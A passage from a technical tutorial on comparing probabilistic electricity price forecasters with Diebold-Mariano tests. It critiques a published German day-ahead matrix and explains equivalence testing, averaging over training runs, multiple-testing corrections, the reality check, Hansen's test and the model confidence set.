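A failure to reject is not transitive either, because two gaps that are each too small to detect can add up to one that is large enough. In the three-forecaster matrix, the standard error is 0.07, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs a gap of at least 1.96 × 0.07 = 0.137 EUR/MWh. The gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.10, so neither is significant. The gap between A and C is 0.20, which is significant with a p-value of 0.004. A non-significant result therefore means only that the data can't separate the pair, not that the two forecasters are equally accurate.

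For this reason, forecasters often can't be sorted into groups of equals. B, for example, belongs with A as much as with C. In the Stockholm results, BMT has the lowest error of the three models, LASSO's is slightly higher, and the Elastic Net's is the highest. Yet at the 5% level, the Elastic Net can be separated from LASSO but not from BMT. This is because the comparison between LASSO and the Elastic Net is more precise, not because LASSO is a better forecaster than BMT.

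Significant wins, on the other hand, are transitive under fairly mild conditions. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, with gaps $g_{AB}$ and $g_{BC}$ and standard errors $s_{AB}$ and $s_{BC}$. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two gaps. Its standard error is at most the sum of the two standard errors, which it reaches only if the two differentials are perfectly correlated. Therefore

$$|DM_{AC}| \ge \frac{g_{AB} + g_{BC}}{s_{AB} + s_{BC}} \ge \min\big(|DM_{AB}|,\, |DM_{BC}|\big)$$

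If A beats B with a statistic of -2.1 and B beats C with one of -2.5, the statistic for A against C must be -2.1 or lower. This holds for both the ordinary standard deviation and the Newey-West estimator, as long as all three tests use the same days and the same number of lags. If a matrix shows significant wins for A over B and B over C but no significant difference between A and C, the tests used different days or different numbers of lags, or the matrix contains an error.

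## A published matrix of ten forecasters

Lebedev and colleagues ran 15 forecasters on German day-ahead prices and published DM results for ten of them. They reported signed statistics, p-values and mean scores, which readers can check against each other. Some of the paper's conclusions are well supported, but its interpretation of large p-values and of statistics near zero is not.

The test year ran from 1 December 2023 to 30 November 2024, which is 366 days, and the loss was the CRPS without the factor of 2. The ten forecasters are:

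- LEAR-GARCH, LEAR-QRA and LEAR-CP, which attach a GARCH model, quantile regression averaging or conformal prediction to LEAR point forecasts.
- DDNN, a single network that outputs normal distributions, Ens10, a mixture of ten such networks, and MCD30, one network run 30 times with Monte Carlo dropout.
- DDNN-CP, Ens10-CP and MCD30-CP, which put conformal intervals around the point forecasts of those three.
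- A naive forecast with a normal distribution fitted to its errors in the preceding year.

Lebedev and colleagues trained each network model ten times and averaged the results, because a network's forecasts depend on its random starting weights. LEAR and the naive rule give the same forecasts every time.

The matrix leaves out five models, partly to keep one version of each type and partly because an "evidential" network's 98% intervals contained the price only 22% of the time. But with conformal prediction added, the same network had the second-lowest CRPS of all the networks (5.905), so the matrix leaves out at least one strong candidate.

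### Checking the signs against the scores

Here are seven of the ten forecasters, sorted by mean CRPS. Each entry is the DM statistic for the row forecaster's loss minus the column forecaster's, so a negative number means the row forecaster had the lower average loss.

| | Mean CRPS | LEAR-GARCH | LEAR-CP | LEAR-QRA | MCD30 | Ens10 | DDNN | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LEAR-GARCH** | 4.662 | | -0.049 | -0.072 | -4.683 | -5.150 | -5.763 | -10.619 |
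| **LEAR-CP** | 4.666 | 0.049 | | -0.039 | -4.313 | -4.784 | -5.400 | -10.235 |
| **LEAR-QRA** | 4.670 | 0.072 | 0.039 | | -4.692 | -5.184 | -5.781 | -10.514 |
| **MCD30** | 5.897 | 4.683 | 4.313 | 4.692 | | -1.748 | -3.087 | -7.387 |
| **Ens10** | 6.087 | 5.150 | 4.784 | 5.184 | 1.748 | | -2.432 | -6.984 |
| **DDNN** | 6.392 | 5.763 | 5.400 | 5.781 | 3.087 | 2.432 | | -6.273 |
| **Naive** | 9.634 | 10.619 | 10.235 | 10.514 | 7.387 | 6.984 | 6.273 | |

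The forecasters are listed from best to worst by CRPS, and every entry above the diagonal is negative, including those for the three conformal networks. The signs therefore agree with the CRPS ranking for all 45 pairs, even though many of the statistics are averages over training runs.

The appendix calls for a variance estimator that allows for autocorrelation but does not name one or give a number of lags. It also does not specify whether the test used daily or hourly losses, though the figures suggest daily. The gap between LEAR-GARCH and the naive forecast is 4.972 and the statistic is 10.619, which implies a standard error of 0.47. If the test treated 8,784 hours as independent, the hourly differentials would need a standard deviation of about 44 to produce that standard error. That is far too high, because the naive forecast's root mean squared error is only 36.7 and the halved CRPS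 is roughly half the size of a large error. With 366 daily losses, the required standard deviation is a plausible 9.

### What an entry of 1.000 means

The p-values for the same seven forecasters begin like this:

| | LEAR-GARCH | LEAR-CP | LEAR-QRA | MCD30 | Ens10 | DDNN | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LEAR-GARCH** | | 0.480 | 0.471 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Naive** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | |

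The appendix describes a two-sided test, but these p-values are one-sided. The statistic for LEAR-GARCH against LEAR-QRA is -0.072, and the standard normal distribution has probability 0.471 below that value, which matches the published entry. A two-sided test would have given 0.943. The cell for the reverse comparison contains 0.529, so the two entries add up to one.

A small p-value therefore means the row forecaster is better, and a p-value near one means the column forecaster is better. This is the reverse of the usual heat map convention. The 1.000s in the naive forecast's row are the strongest evidence this matrix can give that every other forecaster beats the naive one.

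Lebedev and colleagues write that values above 0.05 indicate "no detectable difference". By this rule, the naive row shows no detectable difference between the naive forecast and any of its nine competitors, even though its CRPS is more than twice LEAR's. The naive column shows significant differences for the same nine pairs. Of the 90 cells, 27 contain 1.000, and the rule gives the wrong interpretation for all of them.

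The paper's conclusions avoid this error because the p-values they quote come from cells where the better forecaster is in the row. The paper also states that the p-values give no information about which model is superior. That would be true of two-sided p-values, but a reader could work out the direction from these without the test statistics.

### Near zero is not the same as equivalent

The paper describes the three LEAR models as "statistically tied", which is fair. Its stronger claim, that statistics near zero mean practical equivalence, can be checked with the standard errors that the published numbers imply. The forecasters in these two pairs have no random training, so each statistic comes from one ordinary DM test:

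| Pair | Gap in CRPS | DM statistic | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | Statistic if the gap were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR-GARCH and LEAR-QRA | -0.008 | -0.072 | 0.11 | -0.23 to 0.21 | -4.5 |
| LEAR-GARCH and naive | -4.972 | -10.619 | 0.47 | -5.89 to -4.05 | -1.1 |

The interval for the two LEAR models extends about 0.22, or nearly 5% of their CRPS, to either side of the observed gap. (Because the published averages are rounded, the true half-width could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.25.) So the data are compatible with LEAR-GARCH being anywhere from almost 5% better than LEAR-QRA to about 5% worse.

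Some users may consider 5% negligible, but Lebedev and colleagues count a 4.8% reduction in CRPS, achieved by replacing a single DDNN with an ensemble of ten, among the benefits of ensembles. The test could miss a difference of that size between two of their "equivalent" models.

The last column of the table shows why the statistic alone isn't enough. A gap of 0.5 would be overwhelming evidence of a difference between the two LEAR models, which share their point forecasts and so have similar losses on most days. Between LEAR-GARCH and the naive forecast, the same gap could easily be due to chance. A statistic of -0.072 for that second pair would have looked just as close to zero in the matrix, but with an interval of about ±0.9, or a fifth of LEAR's CRPS.

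Marcjasz and colleagues report the opposite case in the original DDNN study, where they combined the same four networks in two ways, by mixing the distributions and by averaging their quantiles. The CRPS was 1.304 for the mixture and 1.299 for the quantile average, a difference of only 0.4%, yet the quantile average was significantly better by the DM test. The two combinations are so alike that the standard error of their difference can't be more than about 0.005. Hardly anyone would care about this gap in practice, but its DM statistic is much larger than the one for the two LEAR models.

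### Testing for equivalence

A researcher who wants to claim equivalence can test for it directly with the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests two hypotheses, that A is worse than B by at least the margin and that A is better than B by at least the margin. If both are rejected, the researcher concludes that the difference is smaller than the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins, a comparison that *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* also recommends.

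For LEAR-GARCH and LEAR-QRA, the 90% interval runs from -0.19 to 0.17. The larger of the two p-values is 0.36 with a margin of 1% of the CRPS, 0.22 with 2% and 0.02 with 5%. Anyone who considers a 5% difference too small to matter can therefore treat the two models as equivalent, but would also have to dismiss the ensemble's 4.8% improvement over the DDNN.

Choosing a margin is hard, and choosing it after seeing the interval defeats the purpose of the test. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) argues that a test with one fixed margin tells a decision maker enough only if the decision depends on that exact value, which is probably rare. It recommends reporting a margin calculated from the data. Here, the smallest margin that passes at the 5% level is about 4% of the CRPS, which is more useful to report than "tied" or "equivalent".

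A longer test would narrow the 95% interval, but reaching ±1% of the CRPS would take roughly twenty years of similar data, and the market would not stay similar for that long. Firmly establishing that closely related forecasters like these are equivalent within 1% is therefore impractical.

Other forecasting studies have been more careful with their wording. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two neural network ensembles with a naive forecast of the S&P 500 over 966 days and got test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15. It concludes that the test lacked the power to show a meaningful difference, and explicitly states that this does not mean the networks match the naive forecast.

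### Tied on the CRPS, different in use

There is more direct evidence that the three LEAR models are not interchangeable. These are their prediction intervals over the test year:

| | LEAR-GARCH | LEAR-QRA | LEAR-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 50% interval | 55.2% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Coverage of the 80% interval | 84.1% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Coverage of the 98% interval | 97.6% | 96.7% | 98.2% |
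| Average width of the 50% interval, EUR/MWh | 23.4 | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Average width of the 98% interval, EUR/MWh | 80.8 | 98.7 | 83.6 |

LEAR-GARCH's 50% intervals are too wide and LEAR-QRA's are too narrow. At the 98% level, LEAR-QRA has by far the widest intervals and still the lowest coverage, so it must often widen them on the wrong days. These differences largely cancel out in the CRPS. Across all levels from 2% to 98%, LEAR-CP's coverage misses its target by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.9 for LEAR-QRA and 3.3 for LEAR-GARCH. A risk manager who needs reliable intervals has a reason to prefer LEAR-CP that the DM matrix can't show.

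The authors also simulated a battery trading on the forecasts, with price limits taken from the intervals. The most profitable LEAR model depended on the interval level. LEAR-QRA earned the most of all the models between about 35% and 85%, while LEAR-CP led below 35% and between 85% and 95%. Trading profit is a poor measure of forecast accuracy, and the authors didn't test these differences for significance. Still, a trader using this strategy would have had a reason to choose among the three models according to the interval level.

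### Averaging over training runs

The matrix is hardest to read where it compares two neural networks. The mean statistic for MCD30 against the DDNN is -3.087, which would be highly significant in an ordinary DM test, but the paper's corresponding p-value is 0.070, which isn't significant at 5%. Both numbers are averages over training runs, and averaging p-values does not give the p-value of the average statistic.

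This is not an isolated case. The six networks form 15 pairs. Six of these have a mean statistic beyond 1.96 in absolute value, but none has a mean p-value below 0.05:

| Pair (better first) | Mean DM | Standard deviation across runs | One-sided p-value for the mean DM | Published mean p-value | Estimated share of significant runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD30, DDNN | -3.087 | 1.868 | 0.001 | 0.070 | 73% |
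| MCD30, DDNN-CP | -2.700 | 1.782 | 0.003 | 0.090 | 66% |
| MCD30-CP, DDNN | -2.650 | 1.801 | 0.004 | 0.097 | 65% |
| Ens10, DDNN | -2.432 | 2.309 | 0.008 | 0.192 | 58% |
| MCD30-CP, DDNN-CP | -2.431 | 1.816 | 0.008 | 0.118 | 60% |
| Ens10-CP, DDNN | -2.037 | 2.179 | 0.021 | 0.224 | 51% |

The discrepancy arises because p-values can't go below zero. Suppose nine runs give a p-value of 0.01 and the tenth, in which the DDNN happened to train well, gives 0.6. The average is 0.069, almost all of it from the tenth run. The mean p-value depends mostly on the runs with the largest p-values and very little on how strong the evidence was in the others.

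How far the two averages drift apart depends on the spread across runs. The one-sided p-value $\Phi(DM)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ falls below $DM$. If the statistics are themselves roughly normal across runs, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then $Z - DM$ has mean $-m$ and variance $1+s^2$, so

$$\text{mean p-value} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

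This gives 0.073 for MCD30 against the DDNN, close to the published 0.070, and is within 0.003 of the published value for the three other pairs that include MCD30 or MCD30-CP. It is further off for Ens10 against the DDNN, giving 0.167 when the published value is 0.192. The last column of the table uses the same normal approximation to estimate how often a single run would have been significant in a two-sided test at 5%.

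Lebedev and colleagues go by the mean p-values and call all six networks "statistically indistinguishable". But neither average has the distribution it would need for the usual thresholds. If the expected losses were equal in every run, each statistic would be approximately standard normal, and their mean would have a variance of

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of runs and $\rho$ is the correlation between their statistics. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the mean would pass 1.96 less than 1% of the time instead of 5%. The correlation is unknown, so the correct threshold is too.

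Mean p-values have a similar problem. Vovk and Wang (2012) explain in *Combining p-values via averaging* that the mean of several p-values is not necessarily a p-value, but twice the mean always is, however the tests depend on each other. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows where the 2 comes from. Consider how far the mean p-value falls below 0.1, counting the shortfall as zero when the mean is above 0.1. Under the null hypothesis, the expected shortfall is at most 0.005. A mean below 0.05 has a shortfall of at least 0.05, so the mean can be below 0.05, and twice the mean below 0.1, at most 10% of the time.

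Doubling the 0.070 for MCD30 and the DDNN gives 0.14. Vovk and Wang's results also allow doubling the median, which would give about 0.002 if the statistics are spread symmetrically around -3.087. Both rules are valid, but their results differ by a factor of 70 because the few bad runs have little effect on the median. A researcher would have to choose between the rules before seeing the results.

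Running each network more times doesn't add test data, either. Pairing ten runs of one network with ten of another gives 100 comparisons, but all 100 use the same year of prices. If MCD30 happened to do well on the November 2024 price spikes, it probably did so in most of its runs.

Averaging the p-values did not distort the comparisons between LEAR and the networks. All 18 of these p-values in LEAR's row are 0.000. An average of ten p-values rounds to 0.000 only if each is below 0.005, so no training run of any network came close to LEAR.

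### Better summaries of several runs

Training a network once and testing it is worse than any of this. According to *GraphToolbox* (2026), a software package for comparing forecasting networks, the DM test accounts for the uncertainty from a finite test window but not the randomness of training. If two network types were equally good on average but their statistics varied from run to run as much as those of MCD30 and the DDNN in the table above, a test on one run of each would find a significant difference about 30% of the time.

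The simplest remedy is to combine the runs into one forecast and test that. Marcjasz and colleagues did this because the CRPS of their networks differed by up to 10% from run to run. They couldn't have picked the best run in advance, since errors on the tuning data were within 2% of each other. The ensemble has one series of losses, so the ordinary DM test applies, but it then compares ensembles rather than single runs. An ensemble's CRPS can never be higher than the average CRPS of its members, so a network may beat a competitor as an ensemble and lose to it as a single run. The test should use whichever version the user would use in practice.

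If users will train only one network, the researcher can average the losses of the runs on each day and then do a single test. *SLiDE* (2026), a study of forecasting with external inputs, averages the daily error differences over five runs in this way and reports the variation between runs separately. This yields a proper DM statistic for those five runs, but it doesn't account for how another five might differ.

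Reporting the results of individual runs also shows which findings depend on the run. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026), which forecasts interest rates, gives the median and range of the DM statistics over ten runs of a random forest. For maturities of four years or longer, the forest beat a random walk significantly in all ten runs. For maturities of one year or less, the statistics fell on both sides of zero. The share of significant runs is only a description, however, and 73 significant runs out of 100 would not be 73 independent confirmations.

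*Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026), a study of influenza forecasts, overlooks this. It reports mean statistics over ten runs, counts how many runs favour its model, and describes these and other checks as "independent statistical lenses". All of the checks use the same forecasts of the same test period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than "independent" implies.

The most complete approach models both sources of variation. For run $r$ and day $t$, the loss differential is

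$$d_{r,t} = \mu + a_r + b_t + e_{r,t}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected gap for a newly trained pair of networks, $a_r$ is the luck of the run, $b_t$ is the effect of the day on all runs, and $e_{r,t}$ is whatever remains. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) uses the same structure with users and items in place of runs and days, and *DECoVaC* (2019) fits a related model to compare machine learning algorithms across random seeds. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the variance of the overall mean is

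$$\text{Var}(\bar d) \approx \frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\omega_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{RT}$$

with $R$ runs, $T$ days and $\omega_b^2$ as the long-run variance of the day effects. Extra runs shrink the first and third terms but do nothing for the second.

The published numbers are enough for a rough version of this calculation for MCD30 and the DDNN:

1. The gap in mean CRPS is 6.392 - 5.897 = 0.495.
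2. The CRPS varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.286 for the DDNN and 0.149 for MCD30. With ten runs each, the standard error from training is $\sqrt{(0.286^2+0.149^2)/10} = 0.10$.
3. The mean statistic of -3.087 implies a standard error of about 0.495/3.087 = 0.16 from the limited number of days.
4. Together they give $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.16^2} = 0.19$, a statistic of -2.6 and a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.87 for MCD30's advantage.

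So Monte Carlo dropout probably improved on the plain DDNN, by between 2% and 14%, and "statistically indistinguishable" is too pessimistic. The same calculation for Ens10 against the DDNN gives about -1.95, which is borderline. These figures treat each pair separately and depend on whatever autocorrelation correction the authors used. Using 40 runs instead of ten would reduce MCD30's standard error only from 0.19 to 0.17, because most of it comes from variation between days.

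Even ten runs don't capture all the randomness in training. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, also markedly affects comparisons. Lebedev and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters once for each model and kept them for all ten runs. Repeating the whole procedure, including tuning, would probably produce more variation.

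### LEAR was refitted daily and the networks were not

The clearest result in the matrix is that all three LEAR models beat all six networks, with statistics between -4.3 and -5.8. Autocorrelation is unlikely to explain this. Even if the test had used an ordinary standard deviation, which ignores autocorrelation, the weakest of the 18 results would still be significant with a day-to-day correlation of 0.65.

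The result is harder to interpret as a comparison of linear models with neural networks, because the two groups were trained on different data. Lebedev and colleagues refitted LEAR for every prediction on windows that ended just before it, the shortest covering 56 days. The networks' training data ended on 30 November 2022, during the energy crisis and a year before the first test day. The year in between was used for validation and for the conformal intervals. Lebedev and colleagues mention the rolling window as a possible reason for LEAR's better point forecasts.

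Marcjasz and colleagues retrained their networks every day and got the opposite ranking. On German prices from mid-2019 to the end of 2020, their ensemble of normal-distribution networks had a CRPS of 1.348, 14% lower than LEAR-QRA's 1.575. In the later study, Ens10's CRPS is 30% higher than LEAR-QRA's. The reversal doesn't prove that retraining would have closed the gap, because the earlier study's models also had fuel prices as inputs, their input selection was tuned, and the market was much calmer.

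Weekly refitting can substantially reduce a model's forecast error, but the gain can depend on the random seed. *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality* (2026), an air pollution study, compared frozen weights with weekly refitting for the same neural forecasting model trained from three random seeds. Refitting cut the mean absolute error from 53.4 to 42.0 for the first seed and from 52.4 to 42.3 for the second, but only from 34.9 to 34.6 for the third.

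In the German comparison, the DM test showed that the LEAR forecasts were more accurate than the network forecasts that year, by far more than chance would explain. Finding out whether LEAR is the better model would require rerunning the comparison with the networks retrained on the same schedule as LEAR.

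## Testing many pairs at once

$K$ forecasters form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ten forecasters give 45 comparisons. Many studies run two one-sided tests for each pair, as *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) does. Ten forecasters then require 90 tests, one for each off-diagonal cell of the matrix of results.

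If all ten forecasters had the same expected loss, each two-sided test at the 5% level would still reject 5% of the time, so the matrix would contain 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false findings on average. One-sided tests in both directions at 5% would double this to 4.5, and a heat map that colours every one-sided p-value below 0.10 would have nine coloured cells on average. Testing each of the 24 hours separately would take 1,080 two-sided tests and produce an average of 54 false findings.

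### What dependence changes

The 45 tests are not independent. The loss differential between A and C is the sum of those between A and B and between B and C, so nine differentials determine the other 36. This dependence doesn't change the average number of false findings, which is still 45 times 5%, or 2.25, but false findings tend to occur together.

With 45 independent tests, at least one false finding would occur 90% of the time. With ten equally good forecasters whose losses all have the same variance and the same correlation with each other, this happens about 63% of the time. But when there are false findings, there are 3.6 on average, because a forecaster who had a lucky year will seem better than several others at once. Four green cells in one column may therefore all come from one forecaster's lucky year.

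The same is true of hours. Suppose one-sided tests at the 5% level find A significantly better than B in six of the 24 hours. If A and B were equally accurate, the tests would favour each of them in 1.2 hours on average. They would favour A in six or more hours in only 0.1% of test periods if the hours were independent, but in about 4% if the hourly statistics had a correlation of 0.3. With that correlation, six hours is fairly weak evidence, particularly in a study like *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting*, which runs hourly tests for at least 15 pairs of methods in each of six price areas.

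### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Corrections for multiple testing limit one of two error rates. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection across all tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, counted as zero if there are none. Someone who runs 1,000 tests and rejects 100 null hypotheses may accept five false rejections, but a familywise correction limits the chance of even one.

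Suppose four forecasters give these six p-values, sorted from smallest to largest. Each correction compares them with its own limits:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
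| 6 | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Rejections** | 5 without correction | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false rejection, called the familywise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most 5% no matter how the tests depend on each other.

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, and here that p-value is 0.030. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%. If $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true, at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain when the procedure reaches the first true one, so the limit at that point is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5%. Holm's procedure rejects everything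 that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only advantage is its single threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$. It rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even if some of these exceed their own limits. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% when the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. The tests in a model matrix may not meet this condition, because a lucky year for B makes B look better against both A and C, which pushes the statistics for A minus B and B minus C in opposite directions. A version that is valid under any dependence divides the limits by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. For 45 tests the divisor is about 4.4, which can make this version stricter than Holm's procedure.

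The common claim that a model beats every competitor needs no correction for multiple testing if the researcher named the model in advance, because every test has to reject. If the model doesn't beat one of the competitors, the claim can only be made if the test against that competitor rejects falsely, which has a probability of at most 5%. In the comparison of variable selection procedures, for example, boosting with multiple testing (BMT) beat five rival methods in Finland at the 10% level. If BMT was the method of interest from the start, this result is valid at 10% without correction. But anyone who picks Finland out of the six price areas because BMT looks best there has to correct for multiple testing.

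### Correcting the ten-forecaster matrix

Lebedev and colleagues chose not to correct for multiple testing and gave no reason. A Bonferroni correction for their 45 pairs would lower the two-sided significance level to 0.05/45 = 0.0011, so a DM statistic would have to exceed 3.26 in absolute value. Treating the matrix as 90 one-sided tests gives the same threshold.

All 27 pairs that compare a LEAR model with a network, or the naive forecast with any other forecast, pass this threshold, with statistics of at least 4.31 in absolute value. None of the other 18 pairs pass, since the largest statistic between two networks is 3.09 and the LEAR models are nearly tied with each other.

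The statistics that involve networks are averages over training runs, so 3.26 is not exactly the right threshold for them. This hardly matters for the 27 comparisons, because even the weakest, between LEAR-CP and MCD30, has a mean statistic almost three standard deviations (across runs) beyond 3.26, so nearly every run would pass on its own.

The averages matter more for the networks. If they were ordinary DM statistics, 33 pairs would be significant without a correction, 32 with Benjamini-Hochberg, 28 with Holm and 27 with Bonferroni. The pair that Holm adds to Bonferroni's 27 is MCD30 and the DDNN. After 27 rejections, 18 hypotheses remain and Holm's threshold falls to 2.99, which the pair's mean statistic of -3.09 just exceeds in absolute value. But the earlier estimate that included variation between training runs was only -2.6, which would not be significant.

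Even 45 pairs is too low a count, because the authors chose the ten forecasters from 15 after seeing the results of the test year. Fifteen forecasters form 105 pairs, which raises the Bonferroni threshold to 3.49. The 27 comparisons pass this threshold too.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix a wrong standard error, and a stricter threshold makes the results more sensitive to one. If the study had used an ordinary standard deviation, which ignores correlation between days, the weakest of the 27 results would remain significant with a day-to-day correlation of up to 0.65 before correction, but only up to 0.27 after a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs.

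### Is anything better than the benchmark?

Often the matrix contains more comparisons than the researcher needs. A company that already uses one model may only want to know whether any of the alternatives is better. Halbert White's reality check, from 2000, tests the null hypothesis that none of them has a lower expected loss than the benchmark:

1. Choose the benchmark before looking at the results.
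2. For each competitor $k$, subtract its mean loss from the benchmark's, and find the largest gain, $V = \max_k \sqrt{T}\,(\bar L_0 - \bar L_k)$.
3. Draw many artificial test periods with a block bootstrap, using the same days for every forecaster so that their losses stay correlated.
4. In each artificial period, subtract every competitor's gain in the real data from its artificial gain. This makes all competitors exactly as good as the benchmark on average. Then find the largest value as in step 2.
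5. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which this value is at least $V$.

The reality check accounts for the search over many competitors without treating them as independent. However, step 4 gives even very poor competitors a chance of producing the largest gain, so adding a few of them with volatile losses can raise the p-value and hide a real improvement.

Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability makes two changes. It divides each gain by its standard error, and it doesn't treat clearly inferior competitors as equal to the benchmark. With 365 days of data, a competitor counts as clearly inferior if its statistic is below about -1.9.

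In the ten-forecaster matrix, LEAR-QRA is a natural benchmark because it is well established. The largest statistic in favour of a competitor is 0.07, for LEAR-GARCH. Even a single competitor exactly as good as LEAR-QRA would get a larger statistic 47% of the time, so the p-value of Hansen's test can't be much below 0.47. The study therefore gives no evidence that any competitor beats LEAR-QRA, despite the significant cells in the matrix.

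These tests provide little help with choosing a model, as Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, point out. A rejection shows that at least one competitor is better than the benchmark, but not which one is best. Without a rejection, the benchmark may be the best, but so may several others. (Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended the reality check in 2005 to identify all the competitors that beat the benchmark.)

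### Which forecasters could be the best?

The model confidence set needs no benchmark. It is a set of forecasters that contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, much as a confidence interval contains an unknown number. If several forecasters tie for best, it contains all of them with that probability. The procedure is:

1. Start with all the forecasters.
2. Test whether those remaining all have the same expected loss. One possible statistic is the largest absolute DM statistic among them, with a critical value from a block bootstrap.
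3. If the test rejects, remove the forecaster with the worst statistic against any other, and return to step 2.
4. If it doesn't reject, stop. The remaining forecasters are the model confidence set.

Errors do not accumulate over the sequence of tests, because the procedure stops the first time a test fails to reject the null hypothesis. In a large enough sample, it removes the inferior forecasters before it stops. Once only the best forecasters remain, the null hypothesis is true, and the test rejects it at most 5% of the time.

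Each forecaster also gets a p-value, which is the largest p-value of any test up to its removal. In Hansen and colleagues' illustration, the first four tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03. The third and fourth forecasters removed both receive 0.04, because at any significance level below 0.04 the procedure would have stopped at the second test. A forecaster's p-value is not the probability that it is the best.

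The procedure normally requires the daily losses, but the ten-forecaster results are clear enough to work it out from the published statistics:

| Step | Removed | Largest statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naive | 10.62 |
| 2 | DDNN | 5.78 |
| 3 | DDNN-CP | 5.75 |
| 4 | Ens10-CP | 5.31 |
| 5 | Ens10 | 5.18 |
| 6 | MCD30-CP | 4.84 |
| 7 | MCD30 | 4.69 |
| 8 | None | 0.07 |

Every removal passes the Bonferroni threshold of 3.26, which should be at least as strict as the bootstrap's critical value. If we again treat the averaged statistics as ordinary ones, the 95% model confidence set therefore consists of the three LEAR models. The set summarizes the matrix well, and it avoids the problem that non-significance is not transitive because it doesn't sort the forecasters into groups of equals.

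A forecaster stays in the set if the data fail to rule it out, which doesn't prove that it is good. A short or noisy test period can leave nearly every forecaster in. Hansen and colleagues consider this a strength, since a large set correctly shows that the data contain little information. In one of their simulations, nine forecasters were worse than the best by a fifth of the standard deviation of a single loss, and it took about 800 observations to remove them all, equivalent to more than two years of daily losses. The number is only a rough guide, because Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) later reported that a programming error had made these simulations use a different statistic.

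The usual assumptions about the loss differential still apply, and the authors advise caution when the forecasts come from estimated models, especially nested ones. Software is easy to find. For example, the *References* page of the Python package arch lists the papers on the reality check, Hansen's test, Romano and Wolf's extension and the model confidence set as sources for one of its modules.

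### Are they all equal?

Roberto Mariano and Daniel Preve's test, from 2012, has the simplest joint null hypothesis, which is that all the forecasters have the same expected loss. It puts the $K-1$ mean differentials between neighbouring forecasters into a vector $\bar{\mathbf d}$ and calculates

$$S = T\,\bar{\mathbf d}'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf d}$$

where $\hat\Omega$ is the estimated long-run covariance matrix of the differentials. Under the null hypothesis, $S$ has approximately a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. The order of the forecasters doesn't matter.

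For the three-forecaster matrix in the section on conventions, both mean differentials are -0.10. The standard error of 0.07 for every pair implies a correlation of -0.5 between the two differentials. This gives $S = 8.16$ and a p-value of 0.017, so the test rejects the hypothesis that all three are equally good, but it doesn't identify which ones differ. If a matrix includes a naive benchmark, the test will almost always reject, so a rejection isn't very informative.

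The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. With ten forecasters, it contains 45 different variances and covariances, and each lag in an autocorrelation correction adds 81 autocovariances. *Statistical tests for multiple forecast comparison*, which introduced the test, reports that it rejects too often in moderate samples and that a finite-sample correction only partly solves this.

The term "multivariate DM test" can refer to two different tests. *Multivariate Version of the Diebold-Mariano Test* (Drachal, 2025), the manual of the multDM package, uses "multivariate" for Mariano and Preve's test, which compares several forecasters at once. Electricity researchers use the word for the daily version, which compares only two. A "multivariate DM test" reported for every pair of forecasters is almost certainly the daily version. The package also has a function that repeats Mariano and Preve's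 test and eliminates forecasters, much like the model confidence set.

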